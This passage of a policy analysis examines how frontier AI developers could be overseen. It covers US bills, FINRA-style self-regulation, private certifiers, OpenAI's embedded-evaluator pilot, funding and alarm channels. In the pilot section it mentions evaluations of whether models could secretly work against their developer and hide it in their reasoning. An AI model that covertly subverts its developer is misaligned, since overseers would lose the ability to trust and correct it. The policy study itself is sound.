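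A dispute about chip exports involving the same department gives Culpepper more support. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. In the autumn of 2026 the case became a national scandal, and on 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed to a list of companies facing trade restrictions. Public attention seems to have contributed to that decision, though the press may also have uncovered evidence that officials lacked.

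A few cases cannot show whether attention or dependence usually has more effect, because a crisis tends to increase both. It would help to compare how officials treated the developer in an emergency the public never heard about, such as a classified warning about a model, with how they treated developers when voters cared a great deal about AI but officials needed nothing from the companies. No episode in 2026 clearly fits either description.

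The known cases may also be unusual. The request to OpenAI became public because Altman told his staff and someone told reporters. Officials may have made similar requests that stayed secret, or dropped others after a company objected. All the federal decisions came from one administration, which was already in a dispute with one of the main developers.

Nobody can yet test the other half of Culpepper's theory, that business regains influence when the public loses interest, because AI was still in the news in December. The Accord could provide an early test. Its signatories have promised to keep meeting to set standards, and those meetings may continue long after reporters stop covering them. If the standards weaken as coverage falls, without new evidence that the models are safer, that would support his theory.

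## Proposed safeguards compared with the evidence

Under the White House Accord, each developer hires its own auditor, and only the developer can hold back a model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers proposals from legislators, the executive branch and industry for an independent check on developers. The table compares eight designs and a pilot that OpenAI set up for itself. It relies on press accounts, sponsors' summaries and earlier versions of the bills, so the legal texts may differ in detail. A dash marks a point that still needs checking against an official document.

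| Design | Who appoints the examiner | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis's standards body (July 2026) | – | Industry | – | – | – |
| Dean Ball's private governance (2025) | The developer, from private bodies that the government licenses | Probably developers | Whatever the private body requires | – | Nobody; the body can withdraw its certificate |
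| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | The developer, from private bodies that the Attorney General approves | – | Whatever the private body requires | – | Nobody; the body can withdraw its certificate |
| California AB 1405 | The audited firm, from auditors enrolled with the state | Probably the audited firm | – | – | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | – | Yearly compliance audits from 2028 | – | – |
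| FRONTIER Act, revised | –; the Commerce Department licenses the examiners | – | – | – | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government | Probably the government | Evaluators work inside the company | – | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | –; private organisations do the testing | – | – | – | Commerce Department, whose approval every release needs |
| OpenAI's pilot (November 2026) | OpenAI | – | An agreed scope, for weeks or months | The assessors, after OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI |

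Most public discussion of the bills is about the last column. The Gujarat audit trial suggests that the first two deserve as much attention, because an examiner who depends on the developer for business may never report a danger that would justify stopping a release.

### The bills in Congress

All three federal bills in the table would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and how much a developer must prove.

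The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test a model before the company released it or used it internally. Developers would have to meet federal safety standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to stay involved in the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

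Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system, but private verification organisations would do the testing. The FRONTIER Act also relies on private organisations, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. In the version introduced in July, an under secretary of commerce would license the organisations, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The audits would vary with a company's revenue and resources, which would make the bill less of a barrier to entry.

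In Laffont and Tirole's model, an approval requirement protects against capture because the firm then gains little from a regulator's silence. A deadline can undo that protection if the firm may proceed once it passes. Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

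Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the agency has enough staff to review 12. Under the American AI Security Act, the other eight would reach the public without a completed review. A licensing law with no such exception would hold them back until the agency had reviewed them. Developers would gain from a small agency under the Act and from a large one under licensing, so the rule for unreviewed models affects what they lobby for. But licensing would also delay some safe and useful models, and a well-connected developer might get its model reviewed first.

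It is harder to settle whether officials or private organisations should do the testing. Commenting on one legislative blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private market, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also warned that a testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Gottheimer thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

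Andrew Freedman, who runs the pro-private-verification organisation Fathom, replies that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". As with Gujarat's pollution auditors, the effect of competition would depend on who chooses and pays the verifier.

Anthropic has also drafted legislation, and in October *Politico* published a leaked version that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than before. Six weeks later, Dario Amodei publicly proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe models and that evaluators should have "employee-like access",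 according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have asked for less in private than in public. Comparing its later drafts with Amodei's proposal would help show which.

### FINRA as a model

In July 2026 Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Bloomberg reported the same month that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog of this kind.

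FINRA's authority goes back to a 1938 law that allowed brokers to regulate themselves under government supervision. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its money comes largely from fees based on members' income, staff numbers and trading.

The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's new rules, can change existing ones, hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and can remove its officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a brokerage, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA's board also has more members from outside the industry than from within it.

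These protections are weaker in practice than on paper. Congress's auditors reported in 2012 that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance and executive pay. Andrew Tuch, a law professor, argued in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014) that FINRA concentrated on brokers who serve ordinary investors and seldom disciplined the bankers who advise companies on mergers and share sales. If he is right, self-regulation was weakest in the part of the industry with the wealthiest firms.

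Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied brokers who had persuaded arbitrators in FINRA's system to remove complaints from their public records. These brokers were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The complaints had contained useful warnings that customers could no longer see. FINRA tightened the process in 2023.

Allen Stanford's fraud shows how a private regulator and its public supervisor can both fail to act. A committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA's predecessor had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about the certificates of deposit Stanford's firm sold. Staff held back partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so within the organisation's authority. Examiners at the SEC had suspected a fraud since 1997. The scheme continued until 2009 and cost investors billions of dollars.

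Defenders of FINRA reply that the SEC could not inspect thousands of brokers by itself, that the industry pays rather than the taxpayer, and that a self-regulator can punish unethical conduct that breaks no law. They can also cite the SEC's failure to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud despite repeated, detailed warnings. A fair comparison is therefore between FINRA and a public agency with realistic funding. Neither the Stanford case nor the removal of complaints shows that such an agency would have done better.

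FINRA's structure would work differently in frontier AI, however. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk angering almost any one of them. If five developers split an AI body's $100 million budget equally, any one of them could cut the body's income by a fifth by refusing to pay. A law could make payment compulsory, as membership is for brokers, but the body would also need a supervisor with powers like the SEC's. CAISI can't fill that role because it has no statute of its own.

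### Ball's case for competing private regulators

Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, worries more that outside interest groups will capture a central regulator than that developers will. In his framework, the government licenses several private regulators, so no single body can delay the whole industry. A developer may choose one and follow its standards. In return, courts protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

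The private regulator can withdraw this protection if the developer breaks the regulator's standards, and the protection does not cover reckless or deceitful conduct. The government can revoke a private regulator's licence, for example if it ignores violations. Ball's design therefore gives developers a reason to avoid regulators that are lenient enough to risk losing their licence.

That threat is less convincing if one private regulator covers much of the market. If it had certified models used by 60% of customers, revoking its licence would expose all the developers of those models to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate. A similar problem arose in accounting after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving only four large auditors. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial, which many observers attributed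 to fear of losing another auditor.

Legal protection can also leave a victim with nobody to sue. If a certified model helps a criminal to disable a hospital's computers, the developer may be immune, the private regulator may owe the hospital nothing, and the criminal may be abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology disagrees with Ball and argues that liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, would attach consequences to a developer's other duties. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by requiring certified developers to carry insurance that pays victims regardless of fault.

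SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, closely resembled Ball's design. The state's Attorney General would approve private bodies to certify developers, who could use their certificates as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, a more modest bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. A register helps to expose bad auditors, but audited firms could still choose among the others.

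Illinois has gone furthest with mandatory audits. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, SB 315 requires yearly independent compliance audits starting in 2028. These audits check whether a developer did what the law and its own safety framework require. They may miss a danger that the framework does not mention, but an embedded evaluator with time to investigate more broadly might find it.

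### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who will get some of the resources that its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Mowshowitz sets out the terms:

| Assessor | Task | Duration | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
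| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | – | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 | Cannot tell the public about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | – | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

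Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not answer.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Under this rule, a company could still hide a great deal, since it can usually find a security reason to withhold an embarrassing document. An independent person with the right clearances could settle disputes over redactions, though this would cause some delay.

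The rule on employees' statements is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alarm from a monitoring system, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI a partial veto over what its staff reveal. Publishing the number of refusals would at least let readers compare one assessment with the next.

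Critics say OpenAI's pilot breaks a promise about evaluator access. When Anthropic pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as its employees, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI now describes the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors cannot use the company's internal messaging system and that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

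The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also see the pilot as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. He said nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main point, since the access granted is well below an employee's. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so a wider second phase could still fulfil the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot is better than nothing and that the choice of partners is credible.

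### Paying and placing examiners

A statutory levy on every developer would prevent any of them from cutting off an examiner's funding. The levy should not rise with a developer's current revenue, because the agency would then lose income whenever it delayed a profitable model, much as offshore royalties gave the US government an interest in more drilling. Fixing the amount for several years would avoid this.

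Legislators can cut even protected funding. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the financial crisis, it let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on annual budgets. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but the next year Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Insulating an agency from politicians also gives voters fewer ways to correct it if it performs badly.

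Assigning evaluators at random, as part of the Gujarat reform did, would stop developers from choosing ones they expect to be lenient, but few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. A regulator could assign evaluators at random for routine tests and choose specialists for unusual dangers, provided it explained the choice.

A different risk is that examiners who work inside a company may come to see its problems as their own. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York places supervisors at large banks. In 2009 it asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why it had not foreseen the financial crisis, and the staff he interviewed described too much deference to the banks. In 2014 journalists published recordings that an examiner, Carmen Segarra, had made while supervising Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed had dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding, which it denied.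 The SAFE AI Act would introduce the same arrangement, although these accounts do not show how common deference was.

The usual remedy for capture is to rotate inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants and limits how long each may stay at one site. Rotation loses knowledge, however, because a new examiner needs months to learn an AI developer's systems, which may have changed by then. Replacing one team member at a time preserves more of that knowledge.

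Rotation between agencies can work less well than rotation within one. US state bank examiners were more lenient than the federal examiners they alternated with, so a bank faced the stricter examiner only half the time. Each supervisor could also leave a difficult problem for the next one to discover. Written handovers that list every unresolved concern would make this easier to notice.

### Restrictions on later jobs

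A cooling-off period makes officials wait before joining a firm they oversaw. The favouritism in the patent study is a good reason to have one. But the SEC study suggests that a long ban on all industry jobs might also remove a motive to do rigorous work. Such a ban would discourage applicants from a field where companies already pay several times more.

A narrower rule would target favours to prospective employers and leave most careers open. It could require officials to declare job talks immediately and hand over any case involving that employer. It would have barred the offshore inspector from inspecting the company he was negotiating with for a job, without restricting officials who were not in job talks.

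If a waiting period is still necessary, the government can pay staff during it. If ten technical staff left an oversight body each year and each received $200,000 to wait 12 months, the payments would total $2 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Payments would be harder to justify for people who had no influence over any developer, so the rule should cover only those who examined models or decided cases.

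Because there are so few developers, handing over a case can also make it unclear who is responsible for it. An official who is considering job offers from three companies might have to withdraw from most of the agency's work, leaving colleagues to decide on models they barely know. The agency should name the replacement in the case file.

### People who can raise an alarm

Tripartism would let a public-interest group with access to the agency's information act when the agency does not. The US Clean Water Act already has a partial version of this. Citizens harmed by pollution can sue the polluter, but they must give 60 days' notice and generally cannot proceed if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. The notice gives the agency a chance to act and makes it harder for the agency to claim later that it did not know.

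A similar right for frontier AI would partly fill the gap in SB 53, under which only the Attorney General can sue over most breaches. It would also bring weak or malicious lawsuits, some from competitors hoping to see trade secrets. The right would help little unless groups also had access to information such as test results, since they cannot sue over results they have not seen.

The groups must also be independent of the industry. Dan Hendrycks signed a statement against Anthropic in November and claimed that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with it but feared for their relationships or future funding (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). This is weak evidence, because Hendrycks did not name the groups and has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. If he is right, legal standing would not make those groups willing to use it against Anthropic,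 and contestability would require some groups with different donors.

Employees often know more than any of these outsiders. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases and the SEC about 7%. In healthcare, where informants can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed about 41%. This higher share suggests that rewards can lead employees to report fraud when protection alone does not, though other features of healthcare might explain part of the difference.

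Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July version of the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The omission would matter because outsiders may never see the relevant frontier AI systems. A whistleblower channel also carries risks, since reports may contain details that help criminals attack a model, and rewards may attract exaggerated claims. The agency would need staff with the clearances to receive sensitive reports and the skill to sort them.

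Adding reporting channels can weaken responsibility for acting on reports unless someone tracks them. An engineer might report the same problem to an evaluator, a state office and a federal agency, and each might assume another was investigating. A single intake office could number each report and name the official who must answer it.

### Reasons and a body that must act

When an agency closes a case without explaining why, nobody can tell whether it had a good reason or was doing the company a favour. Publishing the reasons would have clarified what happened to the complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53. But agencies may write vague explanations to protect themselves in court, and a full account can reveal a weakness that others could exploit. The agency could publish a summary and reserve the full reasons for its inspector general or a court.

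The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Transportation Department, the department must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. AI legislation could require the same response to an evaluator's warning, with a much shorter deadline. The evaluator would stay independent, and a named official would have to explain any decision not to act.

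Congress may instead divide the decision among several departments. The FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR bills would give it to the Commerce Department, while the American AI Security Act would give the main review to the National Security Agency. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a fifth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million for each day a company defied an emergency order.

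At that rate, ten days of defiance would cost $200 million, the same as the delay in the earlier deterrence example. The AI Kill Switch Act's definitions are weaker than its penalties, because the act counts an incident only if it occurs outside structured testing and involves a system offered to third parties. The attack on Hugging Face, which the act's sponsors cited, began inside a test and used an unreleased model, so the act might not cover it.

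If all these bills passed, each department could wait for another to take the political risk of stopping a model. Naming a lead agency and a backup would largely solve that problem, but the backup's value depends on how much it hears about the lead agency's decisions. Suppose the industry has an independent 30% chance of capturing each agency, and an uncaptured agency always acts when it should. Adding a fully informed backup would then reduce the chance that no agency acts from 30% to 9%.

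| Arrangement | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|
| Lead agency alone | 30% |
| Lead agency, with a backup that hears of half its failures | 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 19.5% |
| Lead agency, with a backup that hears of every failure | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |

In this example, giving the backup better information helps about as much as creating the backup. That favours a design with several sources of information but one official who must decide by a fixed date. Evaluators chosen by different people could report to that official and the backup at the same time. The drawback is that more people would hold secrets about dangerous models.

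States could serve as the backup, since their attorneys general answer to different voters. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have made this harder. The Foundation for American Innovation, which praised the bill, said it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

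Governor Gavin Newsom published proposals in November that would give California emergency shutdown powers and put independent monitors inside AI companies. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature on them starting in January. A state might act faster than Congress. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which would be about July 2028 if it were enacted in January 2027.

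Two governments with the power to stop a model could also give conflicting orders or each wait for the other to act. A law could let California act only after the federal regulator had missed a deadline, but that would work only if someone were required to tell California it had been missed.
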